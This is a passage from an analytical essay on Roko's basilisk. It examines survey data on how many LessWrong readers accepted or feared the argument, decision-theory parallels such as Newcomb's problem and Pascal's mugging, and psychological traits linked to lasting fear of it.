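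These results suggest that few people ticked boxes at random, but they are weaker evidence that few were joking. Claiming to believe in Roko's basilisk is an obvious joke to make on a LessWrong survey, much more so than claiming to have read an obscure story, and someone who answered every other question carefully might still have made it.

A more definite error is that the 75 include eight people who had said earlier that they had heard of the basilisk but did not know what it was. Without them, the count is 67.

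Some believers may have hidden their view. The analyst found eight people who skipped the question about knowing the basilisk but answered the one immediately after the basilisk section. If all eight were secret believers, acceptance would rise only to 5.6%. But this check misses anyone who said they knew the argument and then declined to say whether it was correct. At least 137 people answered the question about anxiety but not the one about correctness, and counting them all as believers would bring the figure to 13%.

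That is very unlikely. The question about correctness had no option for undecided people, and several commenters on the recruitment post said they left questions blank for this reason. People who had only heard the name also had good reason to skip the question. The analyst also knew many LessWrong users and expected none of them to call the argument correct. This is weak evidence, because the analyst added that these users would be offended even to be asked, and people admit a belief less readily under those conditions than on an anonymous form.

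Given these errors, a defensible estimate is that about 1% to 6% of the people who gave an opinion accepted the argument, or about 15 to 85 people in a group of 1,469. The low end applies if joke and careless answers were as common as in the lizard poll, and the high end applies if there were none and a few believers kept quiet. Counting only the 36 people who called the argument correct and also saw a danger in decision theory gives 2.5%.

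The range does not account for self-selection. People badly frightened by the basilisk might have avoided a survey section that kept mentioning it, and people who had left the community because of it might never have seen the link. People who thought the subject silly could also have dropped out. Nobody knows which group was larger, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for everyone who had read LessWrong by 2016, let alone for the public.

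### How many worried, and for how long

Respondents also answered a separate question about worry, "Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the Basilisk?" Of 1,606 people, 142 said yes and 189 said yes, but only because they worried about everything, for a total of 331 (20.6%). Since 75 people called the argument correct, at least 256 of the 331 had felt anxious without saying outright that it was correct. Anxiety was more common among people with certain psychiatric diagnoses, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder.

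The question counted even a moment of anxiety. Far fewer people were worried when they took the survey. Of 1,611 people, 29 said they were worried and another 60 said they were, but only because they worried about everything, for a total of 89, or 5.5%. The analyst suspected that some of these people were reacting to the questionnaire, which had by then repeated the words "basilisk" and "worry" many times.

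A further question asked for the longest time that people had spent worrying about the basilisk.

| Longest period of worry | People | Share of those who had worried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 714 | – |
| A few seconds | 237 | 29.5% |
| A minute | 298 | 37.1% |
| An hour | 176 | 21.9% |
| A day | 40 | 5.0% |
| Two or three days | 28 | 3.5% |
| A week | 12 | 1.5% |
| One to three months | 7 | 0.9% |
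| Nine months or longer | 6 | 0.7% |

Of the 804 people who had worried, 711 (88%) did so for an hour or less, and the other 93 worried for a day or more. The published analysis mistakenly gives the share who worried for no more than an hour as 93.8%, which is a percentage of everyone who answered, including the 714 people who had never worried. Lasting worry was therefore about twice as common among those who had worried as the published figure implied, though it was still unusual, at 6% of everyone who answered the question.

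The answers about duration also conflict with those about anxiety. Only 331 people said they had ever felt anxious, yet 804 said how long they had worried. Most likely, many people counted thinking about the argument as "worrying about the Basilisk". Someone who spent a minute looking for its flaw could truthfully have chosen "a minute" without having been afraid. If so, some of the 93 may have spent a day interested in the puzzle rather than distressed by it. This explanation fits the 13 people who reported a month or more less well, although a few joke answers would make a large difference in such a small group.

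The 13 show that a serious reaction is possible, though not typical. Roko's second-hand report of one person's nightmares and the emails that RationalWiki's founder described had already suggested that such reactions occur, but neither indicated how many readers were untroubled.

### Later surveys

The survey is a poor guide to current opinion because it came before Musk and Grimes made the argument celebrity news in 2018, and before most people had talked to a capable AI. The premise that someone will build a superintelligence is easier to believe now than in 2016, which might make the argument more convincing. But many people now encounter the basilisk as a joke and have no reason to consider it seriously. No available figures show which effect is stronger.

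It is unclear whether any later community survey repeated the questions, and most were too small to help. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) lists about 300 respondents to the LessWrong survey in 2017, 61 in 2020, 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023. If 5% of respondents accepted the basilisk, a survey the size of 2020's would find three believers and one the size of 2022's about nine. Two joke answers could then change the result by a fifth or more.

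Scott Alexander's current blog, Astral Codex Ten, also surveys its readers. In *2022 Survey Results*, nearly half of the LessWrong respondents said they had also taken that year's Astral Codex Ten survey. A question there would reach many of the same people, and a deliberately absurd question beside it would help estimate how many answers are jokes.

### Politeness to chatbots

Some pollsters have asked the general public about a fear that sounds similar. In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the United States and 518 in Britain about how politely they treat AI. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reported that 12% of respondents were polite because they feared the consequences of a robot uprising.

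The 12% refers only to people who use AI. In the American sample, 51% used it, 67% of those users were polite, and 18% of the polite users gave an uprising as their reason. That is about 6% of the whole American sample, or some 30 people. The British figure is about 5%. The two reported reasons, good manners and an uprising, add up to 100% in each country, so respondents apparently had to choose between them, and the uprising was the funnier choice. The lizardman problem is therefore at least as serious here as in the LessWrong survey.

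Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, a poll of 2,000 Americans in June 2024, found a higher figure, with 39% thinking that people's past behaviour towards AI would one day be "taken into account somehow". This wording doesn't mention punishment, and it would cover a chatbot that remembers a customer's preferences. The company drew its sample from people who had signed up to answer surveys for small rewards, and did not weight the results. Of the polite users asked for their reasons, 68% said it was just their way.

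Being polite to AI is not in itself evidence of fearing it. KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* reports on a 2025 YouGov study of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries. In that study, 43% regularly said "please" or "thank you", but the published results don't include their reasons. In a 2026 Talker Research poll of American office workers, 86% were polite to AI. One said that the word "please" produced better answers, and another did not want to get used to being rude.

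People can sincerely fear an AI uprising without believing in an acausal threat. A rude message sent today may leave a record that a later AI could read, so the insult could lead to revenge through ordinary cause and effect, without either side having to predict the other. The polls are also about manners, whereas Roko's AI would punish people for failing to help create it. At most, they suggest that a small minority of the public will say, perhaps in fun, that an AI might hold a grudge.

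### Fear of AI in general

Far more people think that AI may be dangerous to everyone. A Politico poll in September 2026 found that most Americans thought AI could destroy humanity (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) gives the figure as 63%. In a survey published in June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that more American adults expected AI to affect them badly than well.

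Such figures depend heavily on the question. InternetUA's *84% британців не готові передавати ШІ-агентам значний контроль* (2026) reported in October that only 19% of the 2,000 British adults in a Censuswide poll called AI a threat to humanity. Britons may be less worried than Americans, but it is also easier to agree that something *could* destroy humanity than to say that it *is* a threat.

Even the lower figure is several times the share of the 2016 respondents who accepted the basilisk, and those respondents came from a community that had been discussing dangerous AI for years. Fearing extinction requires far fewer assumptions than accepting the basilisk. An AI could kill people through indifference or by mistake, without knowing who they were or whether they had helped it, while Roko's AI has to want to punish particular people and gain something by doing so. A person can therefore be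 very afraid of AI and still find the basilisk absurd, so the 63% can't be used to estimate how many Americans would accept it.

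## Why does the argument persuade some people?

No one seems to have run an experiment in which people read Roko's argument and said which steps convinced them. The evidence comes from surveys of LessWrong users and experiments on similar reasoning. It points to several influences that could make the argument persuasive, some specific to LessWrong and some common to most people. None is enough on its own, because most people under the same influence still reject the basilisk.

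### One-boxing on LessWrong

Most of the forum's users already accepted that a past prediction can be a reason to act differently now. In the 2012 LessWrong survey, 90% of those who chose an option in Newcomb's problem said they would take only the opaque box (726 people, compared with 78 who would take both). Another 139 were unsure or did not understand the problem, and 240 gave no answer.

Philosophers, by contrast, lean towards two-boxing. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, a LessWrong post, compares the 2012 figures with a 2009 survey in which 292 philosophy faculty members preferred two boxes and 198 preferred one. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports a larger survey of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers. Of the 1,071 who answered the question about Newcomb's problem, 31% favoured one box and 39% two, according to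 PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Decision theorists, who know the problem best, preferred two boxes by 73% to 21%, though *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* includes only 48 of them.

The LessWrong post suggests several possible reasons for the gap. Almost everything the forum had published on decision theory either argued for one-boxing or assumed it, so readers rarely saw a good case for two-boxing. One commenter thought the forum attracted people who already found one-boxing obvious. Another had dismissed Newcomb's problem as a contrived trick, but came to accept one-boxing after thinking about AIs that could simulate people accurately, an idea the basilisk also relies on.

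People might also take one box as a hedge. With the payoffs given earlier, one-boxing is better by $979,000 on average if its defenders are right, and two-boxing is better by $1,000 if they are wrong. Someone who gave the one-boxers only a 1% chance of being right would weigh $9,790 against $990 and take one box. The post's author tested this explanation by polling LessWrong users. A majority were at least 99% confident in one-boxing, and 77% were at least 80% confident, so most were not hedging.

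One-boxing makes it easier to accept Roko's fourth premise, that an AI would punish people for choices they had already made. Two-boxers can reject this premise outright, but one-boxers have already agreed that it can be rational to give up $1,000 because of a prediction that nobody can now change. The premise applies the same reasoning to a stranger case, in which an AI carries out a punishment because people once predicted it would.

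Newcomb's problem doesn't support the rest of the argument. The puzzle assumes a reliable predictor, so it doesn't resolve the earlier objections about predicting a superintelligence, about bluffing and about refusing to give in.

The survey figures fit this. If 90% of the 1,469 people who gave an opinion on the basilisk in 2016 were one-boxers, there were about 1,320 one-boxers. Only 75 people called the argument correct, so at most about 5.7% of the one-boxers accepted it. This is a rough estimate because the community had changed between the two surveys. A direct test would check whether those 75 were one-boxers more often than everyone else, but nobody seems to have published one.

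### Acting as if a choice could change what is settled

People who have never heard of timeless decision theory often one-box too. In 1974 Martin Gardner discussed Newcomb's problem in *Scientific American* and invited readers to send in their choice. Of the 652 who replied, 483 (74%) would take one box. People who write to *Scientific American* are not typical, and these readers had just read an argument for each side. But in the first controlled study, which MacCrimmon and Larsson ran in 1979, 17 of 19 participants also chose one box.

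Some psychologists attribute the argument's appeal to a common habit of treating a sign of a good outcome as its cause. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 students to hold a forearm in circulating cold water, exercise, and then put the arm back in. The experimenters told some students that people with a long life expectancy tolerate the cold better after exercise, and told the others that such people tolerate it worse. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of notes by political science students, the cover story was that there are two types of heart, one of which brings more illness and an earlier death.

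On the second attempt, the students' tolerance shifted in whichever direction they had learned to associate with a long life. Keeping an arm in cold water longer can't make anyone's heart healthier. It could at most reveal which type of heart they already had, and the students made the test useless even for that by changing their behaviour to get the right result.

Quattrone and Tversky also described an imaginary election to 315 students. In Wikisum's account, each of two parties had four million supporters, and another four million voters were independent. One group of students read that the independents would decide the result. Another read that the independents would split evenly, so the party with the higher turnout among its supporters would win. A single vote has the same tiny effect in both cases, but more students said they would vote in the second case, where their decision to vote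 could seem to bring like-minded people to the polls. The student notes call this experiment less convincing than the first experiment, because people may not do what they say on a questionnaire about an invented country.

The prisoner's dilemma is a closer parallel to the basilisk, since it involves two parties who must guess each other's choice. Shafir and Tversky (1992), in *Thinking through uncertainty*, had students play a series of one-off games and sometimes told them what the other player had done. When students knew the other player had defected, 3% cooperated. When they knew the other player had cooperated, 16% did. When they didn't know, 37% did. Many students would therefore defect whichever choice they learned of, but cooperated when they didn't know, as though their choice could still influence the other player's.

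Shafir and Tversky called this quasi-magical thinking. People who think this way act as if they could influence a stranger's decision, although they do not believe they can. Another possible explanation is that people estimate their payoffs from a few imagined outcomes, an assumption that produces the same pattern in a later mathematical model.

The two psychologists also tried Newcomb's problem on 40 people. They replaced the mysterious predictor with a fictitious computer program that drew on a database of earlier choices, to make clear that the future was not influencing the past. Even so, 26 people (65%) took one box.

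More recent experiments suggest that the habit is weaker than this result implies. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes experiments in which Americans imagined a game show host offering them $1,000. A machine that has never been wrong in two million predictions has already paid $1 million into the bank account of everyone it expected to refuse. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing. In the first experiment 84 of 99 people (85%) refused, but in the second only 31 of 92 (34%) did.

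The researchers had made three changes. They added a sentence explaining that the machine bases its prediction on information collected before the show, recruited participants from a different website, and changed the questions that checked whether people had understood. The first experiment's questions covered only the two outcomes in which the machine is right, while the second's were meant to also cover the two in which it is wrong. The researchers suspect that the new questions mattered most, since Shafir and Tversky had already ruled out influence from the future and still found a majority of one-boxers.

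Three things changed at once, so it is unclear which one was responsible for the difference. In each experiment, the researchers also had to exclude about 71% of the participants, mostly because they failed to follow the instructions or misunderstood one of the stories. But the difference is so large that anyone who describes people as natural one-boxers should also say how the experimenters put the question.

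| Group | People who chose | Share taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong survey, 2012 | 804 | 90% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89% |
| Game show, first experiment | 99 | 85% |
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 74% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | about 740 | 44% |
| Game show, second experiment | 92 | 34% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | about 45 | 22% |

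None of these experiments concerned the basilisk, but the game show suggests how a retelling could make the argument more persuasive. Popular versions usually describe only two outcomes: people who help the AI are safe, and people who refuse suffer. They leave out the person who gives up everything for an AI that never exists and the person who refuses and comes to no harm. If people respond to the basilisk as they did to the game show, including these missing outcomes should make the argument less convincing.

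Quasi-magical thinking can also lead people to resist the threat. Someone who feels that their own choice decides what similar people do may think that giving in makes the threat worth making and that refusing helps defeat it. This kind of thinking may therefore explain why the argument seems to make sense, but not why anyone would comply.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

A person can consider Roko's argument almost certainly wrong and still feel obliged to act on it, because the threatened punishment is so terrible. The 17th-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued for belief in God in a similar way. If God exists, believers gain infinite happiness, and if not, they lose only something finite. An infinite reward multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so believing is the better bet.

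Some objections to the wager depend on the arithmetic of infinity. Pascal's mugging avoids them by using rewards or harms that are finite but enormous. Yudkowsky coined the name in 2007. In one of his examples, a stranger threatens to use magic powers from outside this world to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people unless he is given five dollars. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later wrote a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Each time Pascal objects that this is too unlikely, the mugger offers more. Pascal hands over the wallet when the offer reaches 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

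The same calculation applies to the basilisk. Suppose that helping to build the AI would take 50 years of work, and that refusing would carry a one-in-a-billion chance of being tortured by the AI for a trillion years. The expected punishment for refusing is then a trillion years divided by a billion, or 1,000 years of torture. Even if a year of work were as bad as a year of torture, refusing would be 20 times as bad as helping.

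This calculation assumes that only one AI might make threats. But if people can imagine an AI that punishes those who did not help it, they can equally imagine a rival that punishes those who did. Giving the rival the same probability and the same punishment reverses the answer:

| Expected cost in years | Helping the first AI | Refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 50 | 0 |
| Torture by the first AI | 0 | 1,000 |
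| Torture by its rival | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total with the first AI only | 50 | 1,000 |
| Total with both | 1,050 | 1,000 |

The two threats cancel out, so the only remaining consideration is the 50 years of work. Philosophers similarly object to Pascal's wager that a different god might punish people for believing in the first one.

The two threats cancel exactly only if the two AIs are equally likely. A believer can deny that they are, so the objection does not prove that the threats balance. In this example, helping becomes the better choice if the rival is more than 5% less likely than the first AI. If the torture lasted a million times longer, a difference of one part in 20 million would be enough. The objection still has force because nobody could compare the likelihoods of two imaginary AIs accurately enough to know whether to help or refuse.

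The LessWrong post defending acausal threats, discussed earlier, tries to answer this objection. Another user had suggested that so many possible AIs would compete for influence over humans that nobody could sensibly obey any of them, especially since each would have a reason to punish people who obeyed the others. The post's answer is that timeless decision theory is a powerful tool for solving coordination problems, so AIs that could threaten people without contact could also settle their differences in the same way.

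Perhaps the AIs could agree on what to demand, but the person they threaten could not comply without knowing what that was. The AIs might also agree not to torture anyone, particularly if some of them cared about humans. The post considers friendly AIs that penalise torturers, but suggests that hostile ones might greatly outnumber them.

The post also rejects the comparison with the mugging because a basilisk could arise on Earth within a few decades, from work that people are already doing, rather than come from outside this world. This is a fair reason to consider a basilisk more probable than a stranger's magic powers, but it is equally a reason to consider the rival AI more probable.

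Yudkowsky and Bostrom presented the mugging as a problem with expected-value reasoning, not as advice to pay. Someone who paid could lose all their money to anyone prepared to name a larger number. One proposed solution is to limit how bad an outcome can be. If no fate could count as worse than 10 billion years of torture, the expected torture from refusing in the example would fall to 10 years, less than the 50 years of work. Another is to treat more extravagant claims as less probable, so a mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. Both proposals have critics, and philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

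No survey appears to have asked people who accept the basilisk whether an expected-value calculation persuaded them. Many LessWrong users learned about Pascal's mugging before the basilisk, and they commonly dismiss the basilisk as another example of it. Familiarity with expected value may therefore make a person more vulnerable to the argument or help them recognize what is wrong with it.

### When fear replaces the odds

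Many people imagine a vast harm, and its tiny probability hardly affects how they feel. Pascal's mugging instead depends on someone who takes that probability seriously and multiplies it by the harm.

Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked students how much they would pay to avoid a risk of losing $20. Students would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1% risk and $18 to avoid a 99% risk. Other students, asked about a short, painful but harmless electric shock, would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% risk and $10 to avoid a 99% risk. Probability therefore had much less effect on what students would pay to avoid the shock than on what they would pay to avoid losing money.

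The students who imagined a shock barely distinguished between a remote risk and a near certainty, which researchers call probability neglect. It goes further than the general tendency to give small probabilities too much weight, which is mentioned in Wikisum's notes on a later paper by Quattrone and Tversky.

The experiment used hypothetical payments and a mild shock, so applying it to torture by a superintelligence is an extrapolation. If the effect carries over, it better explains why people worry about the basilisk than why they accept the argument. The readers who emailed the person behind RationalWiki's basilisk article knew the idea was silly and still could not stop thinking about it. Their fear had never depended on how probable they thought the threat was, so lowering that estimate would do little to help them.

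A strong feeling may also change how likely a threat seems. In a 2014 LessWrong discussion of the basilisk, one member recalled reading the description of hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The member had always thought hell ludicrously unlikely to exist, yet felt that the novel had made it more likely, as though fiction were evidence. Another said that Iain M. Banks's *Surface Detail*, a novel about simulated hells, was disturbing even to someone who found the basilisk ridiculous. These are two people's recollections, but there are few other first-hand descriptions of this effect from people who knew Roko's argument.

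### Stories and long chains of reasoning

Another user told the member who had read Joyce that a plausible story has too many details to be probable. RationalWiki makes the same point about the basilisk. "The company will go bankrupt" must be at least as likely as "the company will lose a lawsuit and go bankrupt", because the second statement is true only when the first is. People often judge the longer statement more likely, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy, because the lawsuit seems to explain the bankruptcy.

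Roko's argument depends on a chain of premises that must all be true. A reader might find each of five premises fairly convincing and give each a 70% chance of being true. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 17%, so the reader could agree with every step and still have good reason to reject the conclusion. For the conclusion to be as likely as not, each premise would need a probability of about 87%.

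The premises may not be independent, since a superintelligence that reasons acausally might also be more likely to make acausal threats. If so, multiplying the premises' separate probabilities would make the whole argument look less likely than it is. The correct method is to estimate how likely each premise is if all the earlier ones are true. Defenders can also argue that only one of the argument's several variants needs to work, but the variants share most of their premises, so doubts about whether a human can predict a superintelligence count against all of them.

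The drop in probability from chaining premises together is also small beside the stakes in a Pascal's mugging. Going from certainty to 17% divides the expected harm by about six, and a frightened person can cancel that by imagining torture that lasts six times longer. Counting premises helps people decide whether the argument is correct, but it helps much less if they already think the argument is probably wrong and fear it anyway.

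LessWrong users know about the conjunction fallacy, and the 2023 community survey included a small test of it. Respondents gave an average probability of 90.9% to a statement about global warming and 57.6% to one about a global catastrophe. They gave 53.2% to both together, close to the 52.4% that multiplication would give. Many said they had noticed that the questions were testing for the fallacy, although individual respondents quite often put the probabilities in the wrong order. The organiser also thought it a poor test, because the two statements did not make a good story when combined. The basilisk does make a good story, so people who passed the test might still commit the fallacy when judging it.

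A long argument has a further weakness when the reader can't check every step. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticise how people think about AI safety, particularly in the tradition associated with LessWrong. They warn that small differences in the starting assumptions of a long abstract argument can lead to very different conclusions, and that such arguments easily hide errors or motivated reasoning (reasoning towards a conclusion one already favours). An argument may become less reliable as it moves away from anything observable, even when every step looks sound. Someone who is 95% sure of each step in a 14-step proof should give the whole proof slightly less than a 50% chance of being correct.

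Leibo and colleagues offer this as a general caution, not an experimental result, and they do not mention the basilisk. But the caution fits the way the argument developed, since replacing Roko's benevolent AI with a hostile one looks like a small change to one premise but changes which objections apply.

### Arguments that people cannot refute

Most people who hear a strange argument for giving away all their money assume it contains a mistake and carry on as before, without needing to find the mistake. Parts of the rationalist community regard this as a failing. On LessWrong, "taking ideas seriously" means following an idea through to its consequences and changing one's life to match. Someone who does this but cannot say what is wrong with the basilisk may feel bound to act on it.

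Leibo and colleagues think people in parts of the AI safety community often treat formal logic and decision theory as a better guide to truth than intuition or tradition. Most readers reject the basilisk because it seems intuitively absurd. A reader who has learned to distrust intuition must find a flaw in the decision theory instead, and few people know enough to do that.

Roko, who claimed to be actually carrying out the lottery plan, fits this description. The later poster went further and, according to one commenter, wanted proof that acausal blackmail was absolutely impossible, not just counterarguments. Almost nothing outside mathematics can be proved that conclusively, so a person who demands such proof will keep believing in the threat whatever the evidence.

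The norm has some appeal, because strange arguments are occasionally right. In 2010 few people outside this community worried that AI might destroy humanity, but most Americans now tell pollsters that it could. Members who took the early arguments seriously have seen the public adopt a view that once sounded mad, which may make the next strange argument harder for them to dismiss.

Scott Alexander, whose blog many of the 2016 survey's respondents read, defended the opposite policy in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019). He described reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history to fit a theory of cosmic catastrophes. Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct to him, then so did the rebuttals, and then so did the replies to the rebuttals. Other eccentric historians were just as convincing, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander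 concluded that, in a field he did not know well, being unable to refute an argument was very little evidence that it was true.

An argument for a bizarre conclusion can be hard to refute and still very probably be unsound. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 100 of every 100,000 such arguments are sound, and that a reader fails to refute 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the unsound ones. That leaves 90 sound arguments and 29,970 unsound ones, so an argument this reader cannot refute has only a 0.3% chance of being sound. The chance would be higher for experts, because they would refute more of the unsound arguments.

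A chance of 0.3% is still far above one in a billion, so the figure alone won't reassure anyone who multiplies it by endless torture. But Alexander's contradictory historians raise the same problem as the rival AI. A reader who acted on every argument they couldn't refute would soon have to follow several that required opposite actions.

A person who always declined to act on such arguments would never accept a surprising truth before the experts did. Alexander accepts this drawback only for notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he still trusts his own reasoning on most questions. Leibo and colleagues similarly think it prudent for outsiders to become harder to persuade as an argument gets longer.

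No study has measured whether people who take ideas seriously in this sense are more likely to accept the basilisk. In the 2016 survey, 339 people said the argument was correct but that its conclusions did not apply "for other reasons". Some of them presumably had a particular false premise in mind. Others may have declined to act on an argument they could not fault, as Alexander recommends.

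## Who is prone to fear it, and what keeps the fear going?

Far more people in the 2016 survey had felt anxious about the basilisk than called it correct, so the reasons for accepting the argument cannot fully explain the fear. The best direct evidence of who is prone to the fear comes from the same survey, whose analyst checked whether people with certain mental health diagnoses were more likely to have worried. The other evidence comes from a few posts by or about frightened readers, and from research on people who have obsessions, fear hell or feel anxious about AI. Most of the people in that research have presumably never heard of Roko.

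### Worry and psychiatric diagnoses

Anxiety about the basilisk was more common among autistic respondents, and much more common among those with an anxiety disorder or, especially, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have recurring unwanted thoughts (obsessions) and feel driven to repeat certain acts to relieve the distress (compulsions). Some compulsions are mental, such as repeatedly going over an argument.

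Respondents with schizophrenia were less likely than average to have worried about the basilisk. This surprised the analyst, who had the impression that people truly obsessed with it tended to show signs of schizophrenia, and who suspected that the sample was too small. If 12 people with schizophrenia had answered, and each had the same 20.6% chance of having worried as everyone else, we would expect two or three to have worried, but there would be a 26% chance that only one or none had. People who were seriously ill at the time may also have skipped the long questionnaire.

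The results give little support to the suggestion, quoted in Slate in 2014, that belief in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism". Autism was associated with worry, but less strongly than OCD and anxiety disorders were. The published comparison also covers only worry, and someone can accept the argument without worrying about it, so the figures can't show whether autistic people believe in the basilisk more often than others do.

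An outsider could still have thought that autism was the cause, because autism is common in this community. The analyst found clearly raised rates of three of the surveyed conditions: autism, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and depression. To use invented figures, if 8% of the community and 2% of the public were autistic, and autism had no effect on worry, autistic people would still make up 8% of the worried readers, four times their share of the public.

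Autistic people also often have other psychiatric conditions, and *Autistic traits underlying social anxiety, obsessive-compulsive, and panic disorders* starts from the idea that autistic traits may make people vulnerable to several of them. The study assessed 40 adults with each of four conditions (autism, social anxiety disorder, OCD and panic disorder) and 50 healthy people. If many of the autistic respondents in the 2016 survey also had OCD or an anxiety disorder, those conditions could account for some or all of their extra worry. Separating the effects would require comparing autistic people who had no other diagnosis with people who had no diagnosis at all.

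No clinician checked what respondents wrote. The survey usefully recorded formal diagnoses separately from self-diagnoses, but someone with severe OCD who had never seen a doctor could still appear in the results as healthy. A formal diagnosis also doesn't show how ill the person was when they read about the basilisk. Self-reports like these can show that a group worried more often, but not that the condition caused the worry.

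One reason for the pattern may be that people with anxiety disorders worried about the basilisk much as they would have worried about any frightening idea on the questionnaire. Of the people who had ever felt anxious about the basilisk, 57% said it was only because they worried about everything. The share was 67% among those who were worried when they took the survey, although the difference could be chance in groups this small. A question about a different remote danger, such as an asteroid impact, would have shown whether people with anxiety disorders found the basilisk especially frightening.

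LessWrong members also argued about whether ideas cause the harm attributed to them. *On the resolution of frightening paradoxes and inferences*, a forum post, proposed that some ideas harm people simply by staying in their minds. It gave the example of George Price, a population geneticist who studied the evolution of altruism, gave away his possessions, let homeless people sleep in his house and eventually killed himself. A commenter replied that Price had also survived thyroid cancer, that thyroid problems can strongly affect emotions, and that a single change in the brain might have produced both his interest in altruism and his extreme generosity. The same doubt applies to the basilisk, because people who are already anxious may be the ones who seek out frightening arguments and keep reading.

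### Guilt, doubt and dangerous thoughts

Research on OCD suggests three traits that could explain why this particular argument frightens someone, which a diagnosis does not explain. The survey measured none of these traits.

Scrupulosity is a form of OCD centred on sin, guilt or moral failure. A scrupulous person might confess the same trivial lie many times, or repeat a prayer until it feels sincere enough. The Penn Inventory of Scrupulosity, a questionnaire that measures the condition, distinguishes fear of having sinned from fear of punishment by God. Roko's argument can provoke secular versions of both, since it implies that readers have a duty to help and that a nearly all-powerful being may punish them for falling short.

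Roko addressed the original post to people who were likely to feel this way. The day before, he had published another post about donors to the Singularity Institute. According to RationalWiki, it described how hard it was to give everything to the cause without feeling guilty about neglecting one's family, and mentioned that some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the money. The basilisk threatened donors who had given, but not enough. This argument appears to confirm a scrupulous person's existing suspicion that no effort is sufficient.

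Intolerance of uncertainty is the tendency to find it unbearable that something bad might happen, however unlikely it is. Someone who fears they left the stove on can go home and look, but nobody can check whether a future AI will punish them, and there is no date after which they can be sure it will never appear. Reassurance from an expert may not help much if it leaves any room for doubt. When Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post, he said that it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would justify removing it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". A person who cannot bear uncertainty might fixate on the word "hopefully", which most readers would hardly notice.

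The third trait, thought-action fusion, is the habit of treating a thought as nearly equal to an act or its consequence. In one form, people feel that imagining something wicked is almost as bad as doing it. In the other, they feel that thinking about a disaster makes it more likely, for example that picturing a relative in a car crash puts that relative in danger.

In *Thought-action fusion as a causal factor in the development of intrusions*, Rassin, Merckelbach and colleagues (1999) induced the second form in volunteers and found that believing a harmless thought could hurt someone made it intrusive. They connected the volunteers to equipment that could supposedly detect the thought of an apple, and told some of them that this thought might give another person an electric shock. Those volunteers thought of apples more often than the others, felt more discomfort, and tried harder to avoid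 the thought.

A therapist can tell someone who fears causing a car crash by thinking about it that they are mistaken. In the basilisk argument, however, the link between thought and harm is one of the premises, because the AI is supposed to target the people who thought about it. Some commenters under Roko's post complained that reading it had made their own punishment more likely. Yudkowsky tried to keep people safe by replying that they shouldn't think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them. But anyone already prone to thought-action fusion, the belief that thinking about something can make it happen, could read his reply as an expert's confirmation that a thought could get them tortured.

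These traits are common but lasting fear of the basilisk is rare, so other conditions must matter too. One commenter in the thread about frightening paradoxes guessed, from the examples they had seen, that a person had to believe certain ideas popular on LessWrong, believe that they combined in a particular way, be clever enough to see the implications without help, and "be obsessive in just the wrong way". RationalWiki adds that many of the people who were badly affected seemed to think of a simulated copy of themselves as really themselves. Both observations come from critics who had heard from worried readers, and neither includes numbers.

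### Fear of hell

The fear of hell is probably the closest analogue that researchers have studied. Both fears concern an extreme punishment, in a future nobody can inspect, by a being that knows people's private thoughts. But believers usually learn about hell in childhood, from people they trust, along with an accepted way to escape it. Most people who hear of the basilisk are adults who learn about it online and find that nearly everyone around them thinks it absurd.

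Cranney, Leman and colleagues (2018), in *Hell anxiety as non-pathological fear*, argue that fear of hell is mostly an understandable response to believing in hell rather than a symptom of mental disorder. Fear is a normal reaction to thinking there is a real chance of endless torture.

This suggests that some people may fear the basilisk because they accept the argument, while others may have an obsession that happens to have taken this form. A good refutation should remove the first group's fear along with their belief, but it would not necessarily help the second group. The first group is probably small, since most of the anxious people in the 2016 survey did not call the argument correct.

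How the fear changes over time distinguishes the two groups better than whether a person thinks the argument is sound. Some people with OCD are convinced that their fears are realistic, particularly while they are frightened, and a healthy person may be briefly alarmed by an argument they have not yet had time to reject. But a person frightened by a mistake will usually calm down after understanding it, while a person with an obsession may feel better for an hour and then find a new reason for doubt.

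### Studies of anxiety about AI

Psychologists have begun to study anxiety about AI in the general public, but mostly kinds that have little to do with punishment. In *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, Jo (2026) reviews this research from a psychiatrist's point of view and describes five kinds of anxiety. Four concern keeping up with the technology, losing one's job or role, being watched or judged by systems one cannot understand, and the blurring line between people and machines. The fifth, fear of a catastrophic future, is the only one that resembles fear of the basilisk. Jo connects it with intolerance of uncertainty and a habit of expecting the worst, and notes that imagined scenarios and warnings from prominent experts can strengthen it even in people who have had no bad experience with AI.

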